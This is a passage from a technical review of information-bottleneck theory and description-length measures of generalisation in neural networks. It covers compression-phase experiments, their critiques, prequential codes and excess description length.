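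The bounds also concern information about Y, not a classifier's error rate. Shamir and colleagues connect the two for documents whose words are drawn independently from a distribution that depends on the topic. If the topics are about equally distinct, the chance of assigning the wrong topic falls exponentially with document length, at a rate governed by I(T;Y). A representation that keeps half the relevant information then needs documents about twice as long for a similar guarantee. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) applied the bounds to neural networks and concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, although an upper bound on the error can show only that compression is sufficient.

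## Whether compressed representations explain generalisation in neural networks

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* gave a hypothetical diagram of how compression might proceed inside a neural network. Two years later, in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks and tried to measure this compression. They reported that the networks first fitted their training data and then spent most of their training compressing the inputs. They believed this compression is largely why deep networks do not overfit.

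A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with adjustable weights, and applies a fixed activation function to it. The outputs of a hidden layer, one between the input and the output, form a representation T of the input X. Later layers receive only T, so they cannot recover information about the label Y that an earlier layer has lost. The 2015 paper proposed plotting each layer as a point on an "information plane", with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. The best layers would lie on the bottleneck's information curve.

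### The two-phase claim

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task had 12 binary inputs and a yes-or-no label. All 4,096 input patterns were equally likely, so identifying one took 12 bits. The label depended only on which of 64 groups the pattern belonged to, and the input provided 0.99 bits of information about the label. A representation could therefore keep everything relevant to the label in 6 bits or fewer.

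The main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its activation function was the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens, or saturates, at −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, the researchers divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into. The estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of these bin patterns. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 inputs produce different patterns and 1 bit if the inputs split evenly between two patterns.

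Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained 50 networks with different initial weights and plotted how much information each layer held about the input and the label during training. In the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers' information about the label mostly continued to rise.

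Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to noise in the training method, stochastic gradient descent. After each small batch of examples, this method adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction that reduces the error on that batch fastest. Early on, different batches gave similar gradients. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient was much smaller than the variation between batches, so the weights moved almost at random. The researchers argued that this diffusion leads to the most disordered weights compatible with a low training error. Such weights would maximise H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input, and so minimise I(X;T).

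They used the same mechanism to explain why extra layers speed up training. The time diffusion takes grows exponentially with the amount of compression, so splitting the compression among several layers is faster than doing it all in one. If compressing by c nats takes e^c steps, one layer needs about 400 steps to compress by 6 nats, while three layers that compress by 2 nats each need about 22 in total. In the experiments, a network with one hidden layer still predicted the labels poorly after 10,000 epochs, whereas one with six had all the relevant information at its output within 400 epochs.

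In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments, compression did not always help generalisation. Networks trained on only 5% of the patterns also compressed, but they lost information about the true labels in doing so. The researchers attributed this overfitting largely to the compression phase.

### A different activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common activation function that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. The ReLU network also generalised well, but the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained to recognise handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, even with a different estimator.

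A single unit that multiplies its input by a weight and applies its activation function is enough to show why. The input is a normally distributed number with variance 1. The table gives the information that the unit's output carries about the input when the output is sorted into bins of width 1/15, as in the original experiment.

| Weight | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
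| 1 | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

When the weight is small, the tanh unit's outputs fall into a few bins around zero. As the weight grows, they spread over all 30 bins, and then most of them end up in the two outermost bins, which identify little more than the sign of the input. For the ReLU unit, half the inputs always give zero, and the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a tanh network can go through a fitting phase and a compression phase merely because its units saturate.

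The result also depends on the bins. When Saxe and colleagues placed them more densely near −1 and 1, most layers of the same tanh network no longer compressed. When they used the full precision of the computer's numbers, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. The network does not sort its outputs into bins, so the way it works gives no reason to prefer one choice of bins over another.

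### Separating compression from generalisation and noise

Saxe and colleagues also studied linear networks, which have no activation function that could saturate. One linear network, the teacher, generated noisy examples from normally distributed inputs, and another, the student, learned from them. The information can be calculated exactly if one assumes a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer, so estimation error cannot affect the result. Some students generalised well and others overfitted heavily, but none compressed. A tanh network trained on 30% of the original patterns overfitted while it compressed. These cases show that a network can generalise without this kind of compression, and that compression does not guarantee generalisation.

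Training on the full dataset at every step removes the randomness of batches, which makes it possible to test the role of gradient noise in compression. Tanh networks trained this way compressed just as much as those trained on batches. The gradients of ReLU and linear networks went through the same transition from steady to noisy, but these networks did not compress.

Their theoretical objection is that the diffusion argument confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Even if random steps maximise the disorder of the weights, this disorder is variation between training runs. H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input for one network with fixed weights, and there is no general reason why a typical set of weights from a disordered distribution should make it large.

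A more limited kind of compression did occur in a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 that were pure noise. A linear student's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but its total information about the input, I(X;T), increased, so a plot of the total would not have shown this compression. It happened while the student was still learning the relevant inputs, rather than in a separate later phase.

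### Why the true information stays constant

The measurements depend so much on bins because, without bins or added noise, I(X;T) is usually either constant or infinite. A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. With tanh units and almost any weights, different inputs also give different outputs, though the difference may appear only in a distant decimal place, so the input can be worked out from the exact output. For the 4,096 patterns, I(X;T) is therefore 12 bits in every layer and at every epoch. If the input is continuous, I(X;T) is infinite. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, report similar problems for ReLU networks, although a ReLU layer can lose information when several inputs fall on its flat part.

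Saxe and colleagues avoided infinite mutual information by assuming noise that was not present in the network, but this makes the measured information depend on how the network scales its middle value. For example, a linear network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 10 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 10 and then by 1, so the two generalise identically. But if the input has variance 1 and the analyst adds noise of variance 1 to the middle value, that value carries 0.5 bits of information about the input in the first network and 3.3 bits in the second.

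In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) instead made noise part of the network by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden unit, both during training and in use. This makes I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights. Small amounts of noise hardly changed performance. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 86 with noise of standard deviation 0.2.

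The researchers proved that their estimator converges to the true value, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. For the small network from the original experiment, the theorem required 4 billion samples for an acceptable error. In practice they used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result.

In the noisy networks, a fall in I(X;T) came from clustering, in which the outputs for different inputs of the same class move so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues show this with one tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class. As the weight grows, the four outputs first separate, until the unit's output carries nearly 2 bits of information about the input. The outputs for −3 and −1 then merge, which leaves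 1.5 bits. When the output for 1 joins them, 0.81 bits remain, which is just enough to tell the two classes apart.

The noisy version of the original tanh network also compressed, and it classified 97% of test inputs correctly. A second version, with its weights constrained to keep most units from saturating, did not compress and classified 98% correctly. The first network's test loss began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two of its layers were still compressing, but the second network's test loss did not rise. A difference of one percentage point on a small artificial task is weak evidence that compression is harmful, but the comparison suggests that compression was not what made these networks generalise.

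The measured information still depends on the noise level. When the noise was 0.01 instead of 0.005, the outputs also clustered but I(X;T) hardly fell, because the noise had already made inputs of the same class hard to tell apart before their outputs moved closer together.

Goldfeld and colleagues then found that the binned estimate tracks the same clustering in networks without noise. The earlier experiments had therefore recorded a real change in the networks, but not a change in mutual information. Binning is also a limited measure of clustering. In the digit network, the estimate stayed close to its maximum in every layer even with only two bins per unit, because a layer with many units has an enormous number of possible bin patterns. Distances between outputs showed the clusters more clearly.

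### Adaptive estimators

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that fixed bins are poorly suited to measuring information in ReLU networks. Saxe and colleagues had set the bins by the largest output of any unit during training. These maxima can differ by a factor of a hundred between layers and epochs, so some layers had all their values in the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues chose new bins for each layer and epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct values. This removes the dependence on scale, because multiplying all of a layer's outputs by ten leaves every input in the same bin.

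On the original task, their method detected compression with several activation functions that do not saturate at both ends. Depending on their initial weights, some ReLU networks compressed early and then fitted, some only fitted, and some did neither. The average over 50 ReLU networks showed no distinct phases. It was therefore too strong to claim either that only doubly saturating functions produce compression or that all networks go through the same two phases.

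They also penalised large weights in ReLU networks, a common way to prevent overfitting. The penalty caused strong compression late in training, while test accuracy kept improving. This is some of the best evidence for a link between compression and generalisation, although the penalty could have caused both effects separately. Across networks without the penalty, compression in the hidden layers had no significant correlation with accuracy. Only compression in the output layer correlated with accuracy, which is less surprising because that layer contains the network's predictions.

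Improving the estimators cannot settle what should count as compression. Binning, whether adaptive or fixed, treats the network as if it had limited precision, which it does not. Saxe and colleagues also found no compression in linear networks, even when they used an exact formula instead of an estimator.

### An encoder that memorises

Suppose that every unit really were noisy and that an analyst knew I(X;T) exactly. A low value would still not guarantee generalisation. In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

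generalisation gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the number of training examples. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain that this treats the encoder, the part of the network that turns X into T, as if someone had fixed it before seeing the training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had constructed a counterexample in 2020 in which the encoder memorises the training labels and still looks compressed.

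A simple encoder of this kind shows the problem. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 20 binary digits, and a separate coin flip decides the label of each of 10,000 training examples. The encoder outputs 1 for the training strings with label 1 and 0 for every other string, and the network predicts the encoder's output. It gets almost all the training labels right but half the new ones wrong. Only about 5,000 of the million possible strings produce a 1, so T has just 0.04 bits of information about a random input. With δ = 0.05, the conjecture would limit the gap to 1.5 percentage points, but the actual gap is about 50.

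I(X;T) does not measure how much the encoder depends on the examples, which causes both the failure and the bottleneck's inability to distinguish a simple rule from a table of random labels.

Kawaguchi and colleagues first proved a better bound for an encoder that really is independent of the training set, as when a team trains it on other data and then keeps it fixed. The main term is proportional to

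√(I(X;T|Y) / n).

The numerator no longer grows exponentially with the number of bits, so ten more bits do not multiply it by a thousand. The bound also includes only superfluous information, I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y), which can be zero even when T identifies the label perfectly.

For an encoder learned from the training set S, they added a second term. If φ is the encoder, the main part of the bound is proportional to

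√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n].

The new term, I(φ;S), measures how much information the encoder contains about the training set. The memorising encoder contains roughly 46,000 bits about its 10,000 examples, because it records which strings had the label 1. This makes the square root larger than 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee of generalisation.

The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest value gives the best guarantee. At the output layer, the first term drops out and leaves only the whole network's information about the training set, as in the weight-information bounds. Compressed representations can therefore improve the guarantee only if the two terms add up to less at an earlier layer. This is plausible when most of the encoder was trained on other data. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling these quantities as one way to control the generalisation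 gap, and do not say that compression is necessary.

The theorem assumes a finite number of possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer, which keeps both terms finite but does not make the first term informative. In the original 12-bit task, a deterministic tanh network has about 11 superfluous bits in every layer throughout training. Experiments on the bound have used estimates that assume noise, so a correlation between these estimates and the generalisation gap is evidence about clustering rather than the quantity in the theorem.

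### From the encoder to the length of its parameters

Yang and colleagues connected the added term to minimum description length. They write Xᵐ for all m training inputs together and Tᵐ for their representations. Applying the chain rule for mutual information in two orders gives

I(Xᵐ;φ) + I(Xᵐ;Tᵐ|φ) = I(Xᵐ;Tᵐ) + I(Xᵐ;φ|Tᵐ).

Both sides equal the information that the encoder and the representations together have about the training inputs. The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves

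I(Xᵐ;Tᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ;Tᵐ|φ) + I(Xᵐ;φ).

The first term on the right is the ordinary bottleneck quantity for a known encoder. The second is the amount that the encoder itself reveals about the inputs. Yang and colleagues then bound this second term in three steps:

I(Xᵐ;φ) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ E[L(θ)].

Here θ is the network's parameters, mainly its weights, and L(θ) is the length of their codeword in a prefix code. The first step holds because the encoder cannot carry more bits of information than its own entropy. The second holds because the parameters determine the encoder, though different parameters may give the same encoder. The third is Shannon's result that no prefix code has an average length below the entropy. The parameters must have finite precision, since otherwise the entropies could be infinite.

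Kawaguchi's term, which also covers the training labels, has the same upper limit. If a code describes the trained weights in 2,000 bits on average, the encoder contains at most 2,000 bits of information about the training set, however many weights there are. Any code needs at least about 46,000 bits on average to describe the memorising encoder. The repaired bottleneck therefore adds to the original method a penalty on the rule that assigns representations to inputs, and this penalty is small when the parameters have a short description.

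The inequalities hold in only one direction. If each training run starts with a layer of 10,000 random 32-bit weights and never changes them, describing that layer takes 320,000 bits, but the layer contains no information about the training set. The chain also does not limit the other term of the bound, since an encoder that merely copies its input takes almost no bits to describe yet keeps all the superfluous information. Yang and colleagues write that a model with a short parameter code is also compressive in the modern bottleneck sense, but the proof supports this only for the encoder term.

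### Two phases in small transformers

The idea of two phases has returned in research on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) proposes that the same process is behind grokking, the bottleneck's compression phase and double descent, in which the test error rises as a network starts to overfit and then falls again.

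The networks were two-layer transformers, small versions of those behind modern language models, trained on short symbolic problems. One task was division modulo 96, and the other was to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so identifying a pair takes 13.8 bits, but identifying the answer takes only 6.9. A network that represented only the answer could discard half the information in its input.

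On the division task, the training error fell almost to zero after about 5,000 steps, but the network did not generalise fully until about 100,000. The estimated information about the input peaked near the end of fitting, as the test error began to fall for the second time, and stopped changing when the test error reached zero. On the rearrangement task, the information peaked at around 100,000 steps, again when generalisation began, and took several hundred thousand more steps to settle. The timing was the same in both transformer layers.

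These results extend the two-phase pattern to a network that processes sequences, and to one trained without a penalty on large weights. But de Mello Koch and Ghosh do not state how they estimated mutual information, which matters because the true value in a deterministic network need not change. Clustering of inputs with the same answer would explain their curves equally well. Compression and generalisation also occurred at the same time, which does not show that one caused the other. De Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest that training methods could promote compression directly and so shorten the second phase. If generalisation then came earlier only when compression did, that would be better evidence that compression causes it.

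### What is left of the original claims

Some networks go through a fitting phase and then a compression phase, if "compression" means that outputs become harder to tell apart at a chosen precision, but this is not a general feature of training. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) similarly notes that the criticism rules out a universal compression phase at the end of training but not every role for compression.

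The claim that gradient noise causes compression has the least support, since tanh networks compress equally well without it. This also undermines the diffusion argument for why extra layers speed up training, although Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did observe the speed-up on their task. They also reported that trained layers lie close to the optimal information curve, but this is true only of the binned outputs. In exact arithmetic, each layer of their network keeps all 12 bits about the input, at least twice as many as the task requires.

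Compressed representations are not necessary for generalisation, and they are sufficient only if the encoder also depends little on the training examples. Clustering may still help, and Goldfeld and colleagues consider it the phenomenon worth studying. Unlike mutual information, it can be measured in an ordinary network without adding noise. But a network can also cluster its training examples by memorising their labels, so a useful measure would have to include whether new examples fall into the same clusters.

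## Description length measured in trained neural networks

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that large, ordinary image-recognition networks could memorise random labels for their training images with 100% accuracy. The same kinds of network generalise well when the labels are real. VC dimension can't provide a useful guarantee of generalisation for a class of networks that can fit any labelling of the training set, so something other than a limited capacity to fit data must explain why these networks generalise.

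In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) separated fitting labels from compressing them. A code that treats ten categories as equally likely needs about 166,000 bits for the labels of 50,000 images. If the labels are random, almost certainly no program can save more than a few of these bits, even if it has the images. A network can fit these labels, but only if its weights contain about 166,000 bits of information, because the weights and the images together determine the labels.

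Blier and Ollivier trained networks with a method that penalises information in the weights. With real labels for handwritten digits, information in the weights made up about half of the total code length. With random labels, the weights ended up with no information and the network guessed. They write that the parameters contain no information when the labels are random, which is true of this experiment but not of a network that has memorised random labels through ordinary training.

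### Codes that include the network

The description length of real labels is the number of bits needed to send them to a receiver who has the images but no trained network. Sending a million network weights in the usual 32-bit format takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as guessing the labels would take. Blier and Ollivier compared several alternatives on two standard datasets, the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10.

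| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational code, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced for neural networks in 1993, describes a distribution over weights instead of exact values. Its length is the divergence of that distribution from a prior, as in PAC-Bayes, plus the average code length of the labels. Training can minimise this sum directly, but the resulting code was about twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and more than five times as long on MNIST.

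Blier and Ollivier left open why variational codes gave poor results in their 2018 experiments. A variational code is longer than the exact Bayesian code whenever the chosen distribution differs from the true posterior, and theirs treated every weight as independent and normally distributed. Training may also have failed to find the best such distribution, or the Bayesian code itself may be long. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proved that asymptotically optimal variational codes exist for transformer encoders. The poor results therefore need not reflect a general limit of variational coding, although the proof does not show that training will find good codes.

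The prequential code takes 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, including the losses from before the network had learned much. The best CIFAR-10 network predicted better than guessing after 1,000 images, but because of these early losses, its total code length did not fall below that of guessing until 5,000. This delay is called the catch-up phenomenon. Switching between models shortened the code further.

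These figures show that networks can compress their data, despite the objection that they have too many weights to do so. They explain less about why the networks generalise. Every term in the prequential sum is a loss on images that the network has not yet trained on, so the code is short only if the network generalises well at many sizes of training set. Blier and Ollivier acknowledge that this is why the code is efficient.

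### Replaying old data

Retraining a network from scratch after every image would take too much computation, so the 2018 experiments retrained it only at a few points and encoded a whole block of labels with each version. In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) instead updated one network after every small batch and kept showing it old examples. To avoid holding all the data in memory, they used several pointers that read through the stored examples in order. At step t each pointer jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes all earlier examples about equally likely to come up again.

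Their best code lengths, converted to bits, were 31,900 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for MNIST. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the code fell from 4.8 million bits in earlier work to 2.8 million. Besides replay, three training techniques also shortened the code. On CIFAR-10 the code length was 46,700 bits without them, slightly worse than in 2018, and 33,600 with all three. The most effective one standardises the weights in each layer. Replay mainly reduced the computation needed to reach a given code length. When the most computation was used on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, retraining from scratch gave a shorter code than replay, probably because networks that start from old weights tend to generalise less well.

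Another of their experiments shows that code length can distinguish between networks with nearly the same held-out accuracy. They overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and labelled each image with the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks that saw one, two or all three colours predicted almost equally well on new images. But the code for the network that saw only red was about 430 bits shorter, because the others took longer to learn which colours to ignore. Nearly all of this difference arose in the first 2,000 images. Code length is useful here for finding out which inputs matter, but it isn't needed if the only goal is to get predictions from the final network.

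### Language models as compressors

A language model's predictions can be used for arithmetic coding of any file that can be written as tokens, so the model can serve as a general compressor. How well it compresses depends on whether the compressed size includes the model's weights. Suppose a model with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, reduces a one-gigabyte text to 100 megabytes. If the receiver already has the model, the sender transmits 90% less data than the original text. If not, the sender must also transmit two gigabytes of weights, which brings the total to more than twice the size of the original.

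Leaving the weights out of the description length is legitimate if developers fixed the model before anyone chose the text, because the model is then part of the agreed code. The result measures how well the model predicts the text, but not how much data it needed to learn to predict it. If the text was in the training data, the comparison is unfair, since the weights may partly contain the text. A prequential code avoids both problems because the sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and train it on the text already sent. The code length then includes the high losses from early training, and both sides must run the full training process.

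For a long enough stream, encoding the weights adds very little to the code length per token. At 2 bits per weight, the LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion weights would add only about 0.01 bits per token to the code for 1.2 trillion tokens.

The storage size of the weights also overstates how much they contain about the data. One way to measure their capacity is to train a language model on random tokens, because, as with random labels, the model can save bits only by memorising. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per weight for models trained this way from scratch, and reports a measurement of 3.95 bits when all the weights of a pretrained model were trained further. At 3.6 bits, the billion weights in the example can hold at most 450 megabytes of information about their training data. If image networks had a similar capacity, about 46,000 weights would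 be enough to memorise random labels for all of CIFAR-10, and most modern networks have far more.

### One sum and three baselines

A prequential code length includes bits that no learner could have saved, because labels are partly unpredictable. To measure what a network has learned, researchers subtract a baseline, but they disagree about which one. If the prequential code length of n labels is L, the three main choices are

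prequential regret = L − n · (final model's training loss),

excess description length = L − n · (final model's test loss),

surplus description length = L − n · (best attainable loss).

For example, suppose a network encodes 10,000 labels in 6,000 bits. Its final loss is 0.1 bits per label on the training data and 0.4 on new data, and the best attainable loss is 0.3. The regret is then 5,000 bits, the excess description length is 2,000 bits and the surplus description length is 3,000 bits. For any learner, the regret minus the excess description length equals the number of labels times the generalisation gap, which here is 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 bits.

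The surplus is the older of the two newer measures. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of representing data for a learner and shows that ordinary code length can rank them differently depending on the size of the dataset. With 60 handwritten digits, the shortest code came from features a network learned from unlabelled digits. With 32,000 digits, features learned from photographs gave a code less than half as long as the others.

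They therefore defined the surplus over an endless stream, with the conditional entropy of the labels as the baseline. This surplus can still be infinite, although they stated that the definition makes it finite. For a coin of unknown bias, the learner's extra loss at step t is about 0.72/t bits, and the sum grows without limit. Their second definition solves the problem by adding up only the loss above a threshold, which the user sets slightly higher than the entropy. With a threshold 0.01 bits above the entropy, learning the coin's bias takes about 2 bits. In the test with 60 digits, the second measure gave only lower bounds, which correctly indicated that there were too few data to rank the representations.

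The best attainable loss is usually unknown, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the final model's test loss, which anyone with held-out data can measure. The paper also restates the surplus for a finite dataset, as in the formula above. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar quantity as the area between the learning curve and the level at which it flattens out.

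### Random labels under each baseline

These measures differ most clearly when the labels are random. Three networks could be trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The first always gives each category a probability of 10%. The second does the same during its first pass through the data, which determines the code length, and then memorises the labels over many further passes. Before encoding each new block, the third memorises all the labels it has seen. A network that has memorised its labels might be almost certain about old images and, for each new image, give one arbitrary category a probability of 91% and the other nine 1% each. Its expected loss on a new random label would then be 6.0 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the first network.

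| Training | Code length | Prequential regret | Excess description length | Surplus description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns the labels | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorises after one cautious pass | 166 | 166 | −134 | 0 |
| Memorises before each new block | 300 | 300 | about 0 | 134 |

All figures are in thousands of bits. For the second network, the regret equals the information in the weights about the labels. For the third, the regret is almost twice that information because it also includes the bits lost to overconfident forecasts. The excess description length measures what a network has learned about new data. It is zero or negative in every row, which is appropriate because there was nothing to learn.

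Donoway and colleagues state that the expected excess description length for random labels is exactly zero, but the second network shows that this needs a qualification. Their proof uses a theorem that the expected value is never negative, which assumes that no training step raises the expected loss on new data. A network that memorises random labels breaks this assumption, and they note elsewhere that the measure can be negative in such cases. It can also be positive when a network starts out overconfident and learns to give every category a probability of 10%, because its forecasts improve even though the labels contain no pattern.

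### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Donoway and colleagues developed their measure to tell whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, brings out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. The distinction matters for safety because someone with few resources might bring out a dangerous ability that did not show up in tests.

For independent examples, the expected excess description length is n times the difference between the average loss on new data during the first pass and the final loss on new data. It therefore depends on both how much and how quickly the model improves. If the loss falls from 3 bits to 1 after a single example, the excess is 2 bits, however many examples follow. If it falls by the same amount at a steady rate over 1,000 examples, the excess is about 1,000 bits.

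Their toy models explore what affects this number. In one of them, a task consists of K separate facts, each example shows one fact at random, and seeing a fact once reduces the loss on it by Δ bits. The expected excess is then approximately

K · Δ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 1,000 facts worth 4 bits each, 100 examples yield 0.19 bits per example, 1,790 examples yield 1.19, and 10,000 yield 0.40. The amount per example rises at first because each new fact lowers the final loss on new data, which widens the gap between that loss and the average loss during the first pass. It then falls as examples begin to repeat known facts. The initial rise has been proposed as a sign that training is teaching the model a new ability, and a fall from the beginning as a sign that the model already had it.

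A second toy model concerns rules that apply only to some inputs. If a rule saves 2 bits on 5% of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.1 bits. A third toy model concerns answer formats, which models learn within a few examples. Learning the format can make the excess per example fall early even when the ability itself is new, so the researchers recommend scoring only the answers.

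A fourth is meant to explain how one label can provide many bits. Suppose eight rules are equally likely, and for a certain input one predicts a 1 and the other seven predict a 0. If the label turns out to be 1, it identifies the rule and provides 3 bits. On average, however, a label can't provide more information about the rule than the label's own entropy. In this example the label is 1 only an eighth of the time, and it provides 0.54 bits on average, exactly its entropy. Donoway and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the mutual information between a label and the rule can greatly exceed the label's entropy. A few well-chosen examples can still show which of several abilities a task requires, but only if the examples are surprising or have many possible answers.

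The evidence from real models is preliminary. Donoway and colleagues summarise results from a companion paper in which several open models with 1 to 14 billion weights showed the two patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a related skill first reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. With randomly permuted labels, the excess fell to nearly zero. However, a model that learned a simple new rule from a few examples would also show an excess per example that falls from the start. A low excess therefore shows that the model needed little data, but doesn't establish that it already had the ability.

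### What prequential regret can bound

In October 2026 Yang and colleagues formalized Blier and Ollivier's suggestion that the regret measures the information in the weights. They proved that if training is deterministic, the expected regret is at least the average code length of the trained weights. This code is ideal for the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary.

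The theorem requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would when inferring them from the inputs, the weights and the training algorithm. No one can check this directly for a real network. Yang and colleagues explain that the condition fails when a network underfits, because the network gives the labels too little probability, and when it memorises strongly, because the observer can be nearly certain of the labels.

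A simpler argument gives most of the same conclusion without the condition. The prequential code describes the labels, so on average it cannot be shorter than their entropy given the inputs, H(Y|X). The weights θ cannot contain more information about the labels than this entropy. Subtracting the code length under the final network, L̂, from both sides gives

E[prequential regret] ≥ I(Y;θ|X) − E[L̂].

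When the training loss is close to zero, the regret is therefore at least about as large as the information in the weights. The theorem is credible for networks that fit their data well, but this inequality would hold whether or not those networks generalised, even if they had memorised random labels.

Yang and colleagues connect the regret to test errors using the framework in *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003), which relates many generalisation bounds to the number of bits needed to send labels to someone who has the unlabelled examples. Suppose someone randomly splits *m* + *n* labelled examples into *m* for training and *n* for testing, and the trained network makes *a* errors on the training set and *b* on the test set. If the error rate is much higher on the test set than on the training set, the split was unlucky. Bucket(*m*, *n*, *a*, *b*) is the probability that a random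 split puts at least *b* of the *a* + *b* errors in the test set. The bound excludes values of *b* for which this probability is below a threshold, and the threshold is lower for networks with longer descriptions.

In this case the code for the weights depends on which inputs are in the training set, so the description must also name the split. There are C(m+n, m) possible splits, where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m examples from m + n. The threshold in the bound for deterministic training is

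(δ/2) · 2^(−2·E[regret]/δ) / C(m+n, m).

Now consider the worst possible outcome, in which the network gets all n test examples wrong. Its probability works out as

Bucket(m, n, a, n) = C(n+a, n) / C(m+n, m).

The numerator is at least 1, while the threshold's numerator is below 1 whenever the expected regret is not negative. Under that condition, the bound never excludes n errors on n test examples, however many examples there are. For instance, four examples can be split into two training and two test examples in six ways. If the network makes two errors in total, the chance that both fall in the test set is 1/6, which is above the threshold.

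With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, naming the split takes about 39,000 bits, which cancels all the evidence that a random split could provide. The second bound, for training with randomness, includes the same term and has the same problem. Even if every test prediction were wrong, the divergence on its left side would be at most log((m+n)/m), and the number of bits needed to name the split, divided by m, is never less than that. Removing this term would not make the bounds tight. At 95% confidence, both also multiply the expected regret by 40, because they use only its average to limit how large the description could be in a particular run.

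The failure of these bounds does not affect the theorem about code length or the measurements that Yang and colleagues made on two sets of image-recognition networks.

### The correlation with the generalisation gap

The experiment used 540 networks trained on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with varying depth, batch size, penalty on large weights, random seed and subset. The correlations below include only runs with a training accuracy above 85%. The regret per example had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, measured either in log loss or in errors. An estimate of the information in the weights, the other measure that ignores internal representations, had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in log loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. The repaired bottleneck measure of Kawaguchi and colleagues had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72, respectively.

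The correlations again exceeded 0.9 across 99 networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. Three runs had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any code length. A negative regret means that the final network predicted its own training labels worse than its predecessors had, on average, before seeing them. The networks in these runs were small, and the penalty on large weights was so heavy that their training accuracy stayed below 25%, which violated the condition of the theorem.

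A high correlation between the regret per example and the generalisation gap was to be expected in these experiments, because the regret per example is the gap plus the excess description length per example. The correlation shows that variation in the excess description length was too small, or in the wrong direction, to hide the gap. It is not independent evidence that networks generalise because their weights have short descriptions.

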